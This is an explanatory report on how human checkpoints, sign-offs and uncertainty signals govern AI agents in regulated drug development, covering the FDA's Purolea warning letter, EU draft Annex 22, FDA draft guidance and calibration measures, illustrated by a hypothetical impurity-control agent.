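# When an expert must sign off on an AI agent's decision in regulated research and development

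## What a checkpoint is and which research is regulated

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long stretches of drug development and other research. They search the literature, run prediction software, process laboratory data and write up the results. Much of this work falls under rules that make a qualified person answerable for decisions, so an expert has to review and approve the system's output before it is used. People in the field call this "human in the loop", a loose phrase that covers both a toxicologist who reworks a prediction from scratch and a manager who just clicks a button to approve it.

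An agent here is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools and acting on the results. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it similarly, as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines, also mentions planning and multi-step action in its press release on the agentic tools it gave its staff, but adds that such systems have built-in guidelines, "including human oversight". Oversight does not belong in the definition, because whether it exists, and how close it is, has to be established for each agent. Feng and colleagues treat oversight as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action.

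### Regulated research

Research is regulated when a public authority uses its results to make a decision, or when those results affect the people taking part in a trial. In both cases, someone has to rely on work they did not observe, so the law or the authority sets standards for methods, records and approvals.

Whether research is regulated depends on how its results are used as well as on their scientific content. Suppose a chemist uses a mutagenicity prediction, a computer's estimate of whether a molecule causes mutations in DNA, to choose between two early compounds. The chemist answers only to the project team. If the same prediction goes into an application to start a clinical trial, it becomes part of the case that the trial is safe, and an assessor may want to know which version of the software produced it and who checked it. Pesticides and medical devices have similar rules, but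 those for medicines are the most extensive.

Good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in the United States, where the C stands for "current") is the legally binding set of quality rules for making medicines, including batches for clinical trials. Good clinical practice is the international standard for designing, running, recording and reporting trials in people. It exists to protect the participants and keep the data trustworthy. A drug company's quality unit is legally responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, batches and specifications (the tests and limits that a batch must meet). The unit is independent of production, so the people under pressure to ship a batch do not judge it.

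### An agent that controls impurities

An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A company has a drug candidate, a tablet that trial participants will take at 100 milligrams a day for six months. It gives an agent the job of controlling the impurities, meaning the by-products and leftover reagents that a chemical synthesis leaves in the product. The work has five stages:

1. The agent reads the synthesis route and lists the likely impurities.
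2. It classifies each one as mutagenic or not, using prediction software and published data.
3. It sets a limit for each impurity in the clinical batch.
4. Once the plant has made the batch, it analyses the batch by comparing the laboratory's measurements with the limits.
5. It drafts the section on impurities for the submission to the authority.

The irreversible step comes between stages three and four, when the plant makes the clinical batch. Manufacturing uses up the starting material, and any impurities in the tablets stay there. The company can still reject the batch afterwards, but only if someone sees a reason to.

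Suppose the agent makes one mistake, classifying a mutagenic impurity as harmless at stage two. ICH M7, the international guideline on mutagenic impurities, has a default limit of 20 micrograms a day for treatment that lasts more than one month and up to twelve. At a daily dose of 100 milligrams, that is 200 parts per million. The agent instead applies the company's limit for ordinary impurities, which is 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 parts per million. The laboratory finds 600 parts per million, which the agent correctly reports as below 1,500. The batch passes, and every participant takes 60 micrograms of the impurity a day, three times the guideline's limit.

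The agent made no new mistake in stages three to five. It used the right limit for the class it had assigned, did the comparison correctly and summarized both accurately, so a reader who checked only the last document would find no error. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent that made a small error and kept going, and raises the same worry about a wrong answer becoming the basis for the next decision.

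### Checkpoint, sign-off and deferral

A checkpoint is a point where the workflow stops until a person has reviewed an output or a proposed action. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a way of building software around agents, the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, government institutes and universities, compares commercial tools from OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain and finds that in all of them the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. LangChain's version lets the person approve, edit or reject the action.

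A sign-off is a narrower kind of checkpoint, the recorded approval of a named, qualified person who is accountable for it. Clicking "yes" to let an agent run a command completes a checkpoint, but it counts as a sign-off only if the record shows who clicked and that person had the training and authority to decide. Software engineers have begun to copy this stricter form. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which agents draft software architecture documents, each document carries the agent's name until a human expert has reviewed it. A practitioner's name then replaces the agent's, and "signing is what transfers responsibility". The authoring architect signs to validate the accuracy of the diagrams and the rationale for the decisions, and a chief architect or system owner signs to approve consistency with the wider system.

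Deferral means that the AI system hands the decision to an expert, who produces the answer instead of ruling on the agent's answer as at an ordinary checkpoint. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's product offers something close to both: confirmation of a proposed action, and a "return of control" in which the person changes the parameters or adds context before anything runs. For the impurity agent, deferral would mean that the toxicologist receives the structure and the evidence and classifies the impurity herself.

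### What a checkpoint is not

Under live monitoring, unlike at a checkpoint, the agent carries on unless the person watching intervenes. Ballerini (2026), drawing on two decades in the pharmaceutical industry, writes in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* that many systems whose owners claim a human in the loop really have this weaker arrangement. She gives no count, but the confusion is easy to believe because both arrangements put a qualified person in front of a screen. The "watch mode" of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, is a borderline case. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent requires active supervision, so a person must be present for it to continue, much as at a checkpoint. But nobody rules on any particular action, so watch mode is a strict form of monitoring.

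An audit comes after the output has gone into use. For low-risk work such as formatting documents, Acharya, in *Autonomy Without Architecture*, a post on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, recommends a weekly check of a random sample. Such a check can reveal that the agent has been making mistakes, but it can't stop the ones already in circulation. A review that follows the agent's action is still a checkpoint if it comes before the output is used. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a pattern in which the agent acts and then presents the results for inspection "before committing or continuing". Suppose the impurity agent processes measurements overnight and a chemist reads the results at nine. She is working at a checkpoint if the results wait for her before they enter the batch record, but she is auditing if they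 entered it at midnight, even though the order of events on her screen may look the same.

An audit can also examine the checkpoints themselves. In its framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that organisations regularly audit whether their human oversight still works.

A request for clarification stops the work, as a checkpoint does, but the user supplies a missing fact or preference rather than judging an output. Feng and colleagues describe a borderline case in which an agent is about to compile a report. One version of the agent asks the user what the report should look like, which is clearly a clarification. A more autonomous version has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. This second request has the form of an approval, but the user still contributes only a preference about style.

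The reverse confusion is more dangerous in regulated work. Suppose the impurity agent asks a project manager whether to assume a daily dose of 100 or 200 milligrams. The answer sets the limit for a mutagenic impurity, 200 parts per million at the lower dose and 100 at the higher, even though the question looks like a request for a missing detail. The project manager may not be qualified to set that limit, and the record shows no approval. In *Agent-Native Applications*, an agent's request goes first to an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, which decides whether a human needs to see it, so a question can be answered by other software without any human review.

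### Fixed and triggered checkpoints

A fixed checkpoint applies to every case, however confident the agent is. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, is a system in which agents help scientists run large computations. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but the user must always confirm before it submits a workflow for execution, even if they have switched off confirmation for routine commands. The agent also needs approval to write to files outside the project, because an unnoticed change there could alter its own permissions.

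A triggered checkpoint applies only when a signal crosses a threshold. In Ballerini's hypothetical example, an AI system sorts reports of adverse events from a clinical trial. It processes clear, non-serious reports with minimal oversight. When a report is ambiguous and might describe something serious, the system's confidence is low and it defers the case to a medical expert, who assesses causality, seriousness and what the company must report.

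The usual terms don't clearly separate the two. In an interview for PharmTech's *HITL and HOTL* (2026), Jason Bryant of the software vendor ArisGlobal uses "human in the loop" for people at fixed places in a process and "on the loop" for people the system calls in when it encounters risk or uncertainty. Ballerini uses "on the loop" for monitoring. Her medical expert would be in the loop by her definition, provided the system waits for the expert's decision, but on the loop by Bryant's. It is safer to ask whether a system stops work for the decision every time, only sometimes, or not at all.

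Most practical schemes combine the two kinds. Acharya would have people review screening of promotional material only when the system's confidence falls below 95 per cent or it breaks a rule, but would require a human sign-off on every regulatory submission regardless of confidence. He does not derive the 95 per cent, and the figure means little unless the system is well calibrated, that is, unless outputs with 95 per cent confidence turn out right about 95 per cent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a similar combination into one rule:

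$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated probability that the action succeeds, $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ is the confidence threshold, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ is a list of irreversible actions and $B_{\text{auto}}$ is the most the agent may spend on its own. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so any one condition is enough. The first condition is a triggered checkpoint, and so is the spending condition, which uses cost as its signal. The second condition is a fixed checkpoint because an action on the list goes to a person at any level of confidence.

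With $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ at 0.95, the rule would stop the impurity agent before it sent its limits to the plant for manufacture, even at a confidence of 0.99. But it would let a wrong classification through at stage two if the agent were 99 per cent confident of it, because classifying a molecule costs almost nothing and anyone can reverse it on paper. The rule applies to each action separately, and the harm here comes from a reversible action that an irreversible one depends on. Feng and colleagues list a related open problem, which is that an agent instructed to seek approval for consequential actions may have no reliable way to identify them.

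### The two jobs of a sign-off

A sign-off can catch errors and establish who answers for the decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law uses people in automated systems, calls these the corrective and accountability roles, two of the nine it describes for such people.

Their example of the first is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to identify fraud and begin seizing wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit later found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The comparison is rough, because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, and 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate. But the difference illustrates the reduction in errors that people hope for when they add a reviewer.

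A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person can fairly be held responsible only if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But an organisation can still hold someone responsible who has none of these, and a "mere powerless presence" may be enough for that. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", a term from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's work on automation in aviation.

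This can easily happen with the impurity agent. On a Friday afternoon, the company's toxicologist receives a table of forty impurities, each with a classification and a limit, and a line for her signature. The table leaves out the chemical structures and the prediction software's output, and the plant starts on Monday. She signs, and the record now lists her as the qualified person who approved the classifications. If an inspector asks who decided that impurity 23 was harmless, the company can name her. Her sign-off assigned responsibility, but the agent had misclassified impurity 23, and she could not have detected the error from the table, however conscientious she was.

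*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that the law should consider the arrangement before scapegoating the person in it. Giving the toxicologist the structures, the predictions and a few more days would make it possible for her to find the error. She could still miss it, because people tend to accept automated recommendations without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Responsibility might counteract this bias, since a person who must answer for a decision has a reason to read the evidence closely.

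The company that runs this agent therefore has to decide which of the forty classifications need a toxicologist. It also has to decide when she sees them, because the plant can't undo a batch once it's made. And it should want to know whether the final decision, after she signs, is better than the one the agent would have reached without her.

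## What regulators require of a human sign-off

### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. A warning letter is a formal notice of serious violations, after which the agency can seize the products or seek a court injunction. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the agency had cited a manufacturer for improper reliance on AI under good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules.

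According to the FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with the agency's rules. The agents wrote its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the standing instructions for making each batch. The company then failed to check these documents for accuracy and compliance. The FDA treated this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications. The regulation dates from the 1970s and doesn't mention AI, but the duty applies to the document regardless of who or what drafted it.

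The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its agent "never told" it. An omission like this is harder to catch than a wrong number, because every sentence in the agent's procedures might have been correct. Only a reviewer who already knew the rule would have noticed that validation was missing.

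Purolea is poor evidence of how dangerous agents are, though. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and the company released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit didn't make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. A firm like that would probably have had bad procedures whoever wrote them. The letter matters more because it says that if Purolea resumes production with the help of AI, any output or recommendation from an agent "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. This fixed checkpoint would cover all forty of the impurity agent's classifications and all forty of its limits. The FDA addressed the condition to one firm with a bad record, and a lawyer who spoke to Eglovitch for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not think it meant that the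 agency opposes AI.

In the same letter, the FDA also discusses Purolea's reliance on its ingredient suppliers' certificates of analysis. The regulations allow this if the manufacturer tests the identity of each lot and periodically establishes that the supplier's results are reliable. A company may skip much of the checking once it has evidence of a supplier's accuracy. By contrast, the FDA wanted a person to clear all of the agent's output, but it didn't ask Purolea to measure the accuracy of either the agent or the person.

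### The EU's draft Annex 22

The EU is writing rules specifically for AI in medicines manufacturing, which would become Annex 22 of its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex in cooperation with PIC/S, an international network of GMP inspectorates. The consultation ran from July to October 2025. The joint text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is six pages long.

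The draft covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, meaning it doesn't learn in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A company can then test the model and know that it will behave the same way afterwards, though this doesn't make it accurate. A deterministic classifier that mistakes impurity 23 for harmless will make the same mistake on every run. Generative AI and large language models, the technology inside most current agents, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A language model with frozen weights is static, and with random sampling switched off it is close to deterministic, but the draft excludes the whole class by name.

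The draft would bar the impurity agent from comparing a batch with its limits, even if a chemist signed off on the result, because that comparison directly affects product quality. It accepts human review as a safeguard for language models only in non-critical work, where qualified staff must take responsibility for making sure the outputs are suitable. The draft calls this "human-in-the-loop". The company could still use a conventional mutagenicity program, which is static and deterministic, and have the agent only pass it the structures. The draft leaves open whether an agent that chooses the inputs and interprets the results would become part of the critical application.

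**No decrease (4.3).** The acceptance criteria for a model must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. A company therefore has to know how well its people did the job before. Suppose toxicologists working without the agent recognize 95 per cent of mutagenic impurities. If a model misses none of the $n$ known mutagenic compounds in a test, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the model is at least as good when

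$$0.95^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

which requires 59 compounds. If the model misses one, the company needs 93. Clause 5.3 adds that someone must verify the correct answers for the test set to a very high standard, for example through several independent experts or laboratory tests. All this applies to the model, however. The draft has no matching clause under which the model and its reviewer together must do as well as the toxicologist did alone.

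**Confidence and the "undecided" outcome (9.1 and 9.2).** During testing, the system should record the model's confidence in each prediction. The model should also have a threshold so that it makes predictions "only when suitable", and the company should consider having it return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. This is the draft's version of a triggered checkpoint, but it is weak because it doesn't set a number for the threshold, require calibration, or specify that undecided cases go to a person.

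**Less testing in exchange for a monitored operator (3.3 and 10.5).** Both clauses apply where a model contributes to a person's decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process", and keep records. Someone may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

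In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade and thinks the human side is harder. In his experience, companies usually know how to test software but are much less used to demonstrating that their reviewers are consistent. He has seen this problem at a client whose quality team approved a series of plausible but wrong risk classifications.

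Allowing less testing of the model in exchange for monitoring the reviewer's consistency has two weaknesses. A toxicologist who approves all forty classifications every time is perfectly consistent, even if some are wrong. The monitoring is also required only when testing is reduced, so if the company tests the model fully and still has her sign, neither clause requires anyone to check whether her review catches errors.

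### Industry's objections and the regulators' response

The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, and ISPE (2025) submitted some of the most detailed. It objects mainly to the exclusion of generative and other probabilistic models, which it would allow in critical applications if a company evaluates them rigorously and justifies their use by the risk involved. It also objects to sorting applications into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees and the draft never defines a "direct impact". The second objection is fair, because whether the impurity agent may classify a molecule depends on whether a wrong classification affects patients directly or only through the limit that follows from it.

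ISPE is less convincing on clause 4.3. It points out that AI may change a process too much for a direct comparison with the old one, and it would accept equivalent performance. But a direct comparison is usually possible when a model takes over a classification that people used to make.

ISPE objects to clause 10.5 because it prefers triggered checkpoints to fixed ones. It argues that automated monitoring can alert experts when an anomaly crosses a threshold, so that people review outputs "only when necessary". The clause is milder than this objection suggests, because whether every output must be reviewed depends on criticality and the amount of testing. ISPE's alternative would save a lot of reviewing time, but it works only if wrong outputs tend to look anomalous, and the misclassification of impurity 23 might not look anomalous.

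At a meeting with regulators on 4 February 2026, trade associations repeated the request to allow language models in critical work, according to notes published by EMA (2026). The regulators replied that they had no current position and would pass the comments to the drafters. They also warned against expecting very detailed rules, since many questions depend on context and responsibility stays with the companies. By May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of GMP inspectors, had told Cell & Gene (2026) that the feedback clearly favoured an approach based on risk and use over one based purely on the type of technology.

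The EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in medicines manufacturing. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the agency's questions. The agency wanted to know how much human oversight a company still needs once it has guardrails, which are software controls that block or flag bad outputs, and whether that oversight is "sufficient to ensure accuracy, traceability, and accountability". It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. It had invited academics and other regulators, but people from industry bodies lead all six topics in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). The draft agenda allots 35 minutes to human oversight and accountability, plus 20 for questions.

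Drapeau (2026), in *The Ban May Not Survive. It Does Not Matter*, argues that lifting the exclusion would change little because other clauses would still keep language models out. A company can't prove that its test data are independent of training data it has never seen, and a model's explanations and stated probabilities may not reflect how it reached its answer. The second objection is serious, but the first is weaker because clause 6.1 allows a company to collect its test data after training has finished. The company with the impurity agent could run new laboratory tests for mutagenicity on its own unpublished compounds, and the results couldn't be in any earlier model's training data.

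In February, the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online's newsletter of 17 November still called it a draft. Guidance for AI outside manufacturing is expected later. Notes from a June meeting (EMA, 2026) give 2027 as the target for guidance on clinical development.

### How a reviewer changes model risk in the FDA's draft guidance

The FDA took a different route from the EU with its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which excludes no type of model. It covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including decisions a company makes itself under GMP. It leaves out drug discovery, and uses such as drafting a submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a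 study. The guidance would therefore cover the impurity agent's classifications and limits, but not most of the drafting at stage five.

The guidance has seven steps. A company defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, then assesses the risk of using the model in that role. It plans how to show that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. Evidence and oversight should increase with the risk.

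Model risk combines the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is the weight the model's output carries in the decision compared with other evidence. Consequence is the harm that would follow if the decision were wrong. The same software can therefore be high risk in one role and lower risk in another.

A human reviewer can't change the consequence of a wrong decision. If the company wrongly treats impurity 23 as harmless, participants take the same excess of it whoever signed. She can reduce the agent's influence, but only if she adds evidence or judgement of her own. If the toxicologist receives the structure, searches for test data on similar molecules and forms her own view, much as experts already do under ICH M7 when predictions conflict, the agent's answer is one piece of evidence among several. If she signs a table that contains only the agent's conclusions,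 the agent's output is still the whole basis for the decision, and her signature does not reduce its influence.

One of the FDA's examples in the guidance supports this reading. A manufacturer uses AI to inspect how full its vials are. It also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release, and this second source of evidence lowers the model's influence. In the other example, a model decides on its own which trial participants can go home after a dose and which need closer monitoring because of a life-threatening side effect. Its influence and the consequence of an error are both high.

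The company describes the model's role, and "an expert reviews each prediction" is true of both toxicologists above. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to ask what each had in front of her and how often she disagreed with the agent. The answers would still leave some doubt, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be careless or may be working with an excellent agent.

The guidance is still a draft and doesn't bind anyone, according to the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In February, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* that the agency's drug centre also planned guidance on AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing. The centre added more topics to its list in July, including software assurance for AI, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

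The timing is uncertain because Marty Makary, the commissioner who had pushed AI hardest, left in 2026, as did the chief AI officer. Tala Fakhouri, the contact person for the 2025 draft, said in Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. The acting commissioner has called AI a top priority. RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reports that in November the agency began using "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its official publications, which affects searches for newer documents.

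### The joint principles and the AI Act

On 14 January 2026, the FDA announced ten principles for good AI practice in drug development, written with the EMA (FDA, 2026). They are short, general and not binding. Under one of them, companies would assess the performance of the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, so they would test the agent together with the toxicologist who signs off on its decisions. The EMA had already looked at such a combination in 2025, when it qualified AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies.

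Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to a general legal standard for human oversight. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

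Article 14 doesn't apply to most of the work described here, though. The Act's lists of high-risk uses include medical devices and recruitment software, for example, but not the manufacture of medicines. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that uses the same agent to explore molecules and check clinical batches could not safely rely on that exemption, because research would not be the agent's sole purpose. Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

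### A review that works or a review on record

The five texts differ most in the evidence they would require from the company.

| Text | Force | The reviewer's task | Evidence that the review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purolea letter | Binding regulation, applied to one firm | Review and clear every output | None specified |
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft | Up to a review of every output, if the company tested the model less | Monitoring of the operator's training and consistency |
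| FDA draft guidance | Draft, not binding | Depends on the model's role | Depends on model risk |
| FDA–EMA principles | Not binding | Not specified | Assessment of people and AI together |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, high-risk systems only | Understand, override or stop the system | A design that allows effective oversight |

All five texts are meant to ensure that the review works. The FDA wanted Purolea's documents to be "accurate and actually compliant", and a signature on an inaccurate procedure would not have met that standard. But none of the texts sets a minimum detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer must catch. The only one that clearly calls for testing the person and the AI together is not binding. In practice, this favours the record of a sign-off over the quality of the review. An inspector can see in minutes whether someone signed, but can find out whether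 the review worked only by redoing it or by finding an error that the reviewer missed.

GMP already has a better model in its rules for workers who inspect vials of sterile medicine by eye for particles and cracks. Annex 1 of the EU guidelines requires these workers to requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects, under conditions that account for fatigue and line speed. If regulatory inspectors took "like any other manual process" in clause 3.3 of the draft to require a similar test, the company would have to add some known mutagenic impurities, labelled harmless, to the toxicologist's table and count how many she caught. The draft permits that reading but doesn't require it, so a company could also comply with a training certificate and a complete set of signatures.

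## How an agent's uncertainty is measured

The "undecided" outcome in the EU's draft Annex 22 depends on a model's confidence, but the draft doesn't specify how to calculate it. Several methods exist for agents built on language models, and they can give different results for the same output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 papers, points out that researchers developed most of these methods for systems that answer one question at a time. But the impurity agent makes a chain of decisions, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

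### Calibration and ranking

Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, has an exact definition. Let $Y = 1$ stand for a right output and $c$ for its confidence. Then, for every value $p$ that occurs,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of outputs that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. An error of 0.10 means confidence is off by about ten percentage points on average, though the figure depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen.

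Calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for finding errors. Finding errors requires higher confidence in right outputs than in wrong ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, wrong outputs tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

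Suppose the impurity agent gets four of its forty classifications wrong, and the company sends every classification with a confidence below 0.95 to the toxicologist. What she receives depends on how the agent's confidence behaves:

| Confidence reported | Calibrated | AUROC | Sent to her | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for all forty | Yes | 0.50 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.99 for the 36 right, 0.97 for the 4 wrong | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
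| 1.00 for 30 right ones, 0.60 for the other 10 | Yes | 0.92 | 10 | 4 |

If the agent reports a confidence of 0.90 for every classification, the trigger sends her all of them, or none if the company lowers the threshold to 0.85. Scores of 0.99 for correct classifications and 0.97 for errors separate the two perfectly, but both are above the threshold, so the trigger never fires. A threshold of 0.98 would have caught all four errors, but the company could have found that number only by checking many earlier classifications against the correct answers. When the confidence is calibrated, the company can set the threshold directly from the costs of an error and of a review, as in Chow's rule.

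Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A company can check some past outputs and fit a curve that converts the reported confidence into the observed success rate. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, 25 checked runs improved calibration in about three quarters of resamples, and 200 improved it in almost all of them. But the standard curves preserve the order of the scores, so they can't improve a bad ranking. For one small agent, recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.650 to below 0.001 by assigning nearly the same low chance of success at every point, but the AUROC was then 0.498, about what random guessing would give.

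### Signals from a single answer

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. The developer has the agent write a confidence number next to each answer, which adds only one line of text and works even when the model's maker gives no access to its internals. But the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and the number may not reflect how the model reached the answer. According to Lin and colleagues' review, models tend to give high, round numbers, the wording of the request changes the result, and training on human preferences can make overconfidence worse.

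A model's stated confidence can be too high or too low. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values from images of charts and tables. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3 per cent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 97.8 out of 100. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 97.1 per cent of the time, with an average of 89.3. A company that replaced one model with the other and kept the same confidence threshold would send a different set of decisions to experts for review.

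*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the most telling test for research, in which 15 models predicted the results of 405 recent experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and their accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever confidence they stated. Human experts in the same subfields were also right about 20 per cent of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment to about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy also rose with the experts' ratings, so those ratings were a better guide to the models' errors than the models' own confidence. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

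Token probabilities come from the model's calculations instead of its text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. If the $n$ tokens of an answer had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity of the answer is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

which is 1 when every token was certain and grows as the model becomes less sure. For an answer of one word, such as a class, a developer can use the top probability or its margin over the runner-up. In a variant called P(True), the model sees its own answer, and the signal is the probability it gives to the word "True".

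All of this requires access that many commercial models don't offer. Perplexity also mixes uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. If the model's probability is split between "non-mutagenic" and "not a mutagen", its perplexity rises even though both mean the same thing.

Letting a model reason for longer can make its uncertainty signal less reliable. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) studies small agents that hand an action to a larger model when the action's perplexity is too high. Such an agent often settles on an action long before it stops reasoning. With further reasoning, the perplexity of a poor action can fall below the threshold, so the agent doesn't defer to the larger model. The paper's system therefore stops the reasoning once the action has stabilized and measures the uncertainty then.

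### Agreement among samples and between models

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. If nine of ten answers mean that impurity 23 is harmless and one means that it is mutagenic, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, and ten answers that agree give zero, however differently they are worded.

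Sampled actions are harder to group than sampled statements. Two different database queries can return the same result, and a single query can return different results if it is run on another day. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since ten samples at each of fifty steps means 500 generations. And no one can rerun the manufacture of a batch to see whether the agent would choose the same limits again.

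The more basic weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by participants in a graduate course, 50 for each case. On hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those. GPT-4.1 is an old model that did badly on these questions, so that error rate is no guide to current ones. The comparison with a smaller version of the model is more useful. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often (89 per cent against 82) but were slightly less accurate (48 per cent against 52). Shuffling the answer options showed that part of the agreement came from a bias towards certain positions in the list.

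Asking different models should help, because their mistakes might differ. If two models each misclassify 10 per cent of impurities and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent. If they misclassify the same impurities, both will be wrong on 10 per cent, and they will always agree because there are only two classes. In an exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models, Ding found that GPT and the two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore useful, but less so than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

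### Unfamiliar inputs and sets of answers

A test for out-of-domain inputs examines the question an agent is given rather than its answer. For a program that predicts mutagenicity, the test might measure how closely a new molecule resembles those in the training data. A language model's training data are usually secret, so a developer has to compare new inputs with some other reference set.

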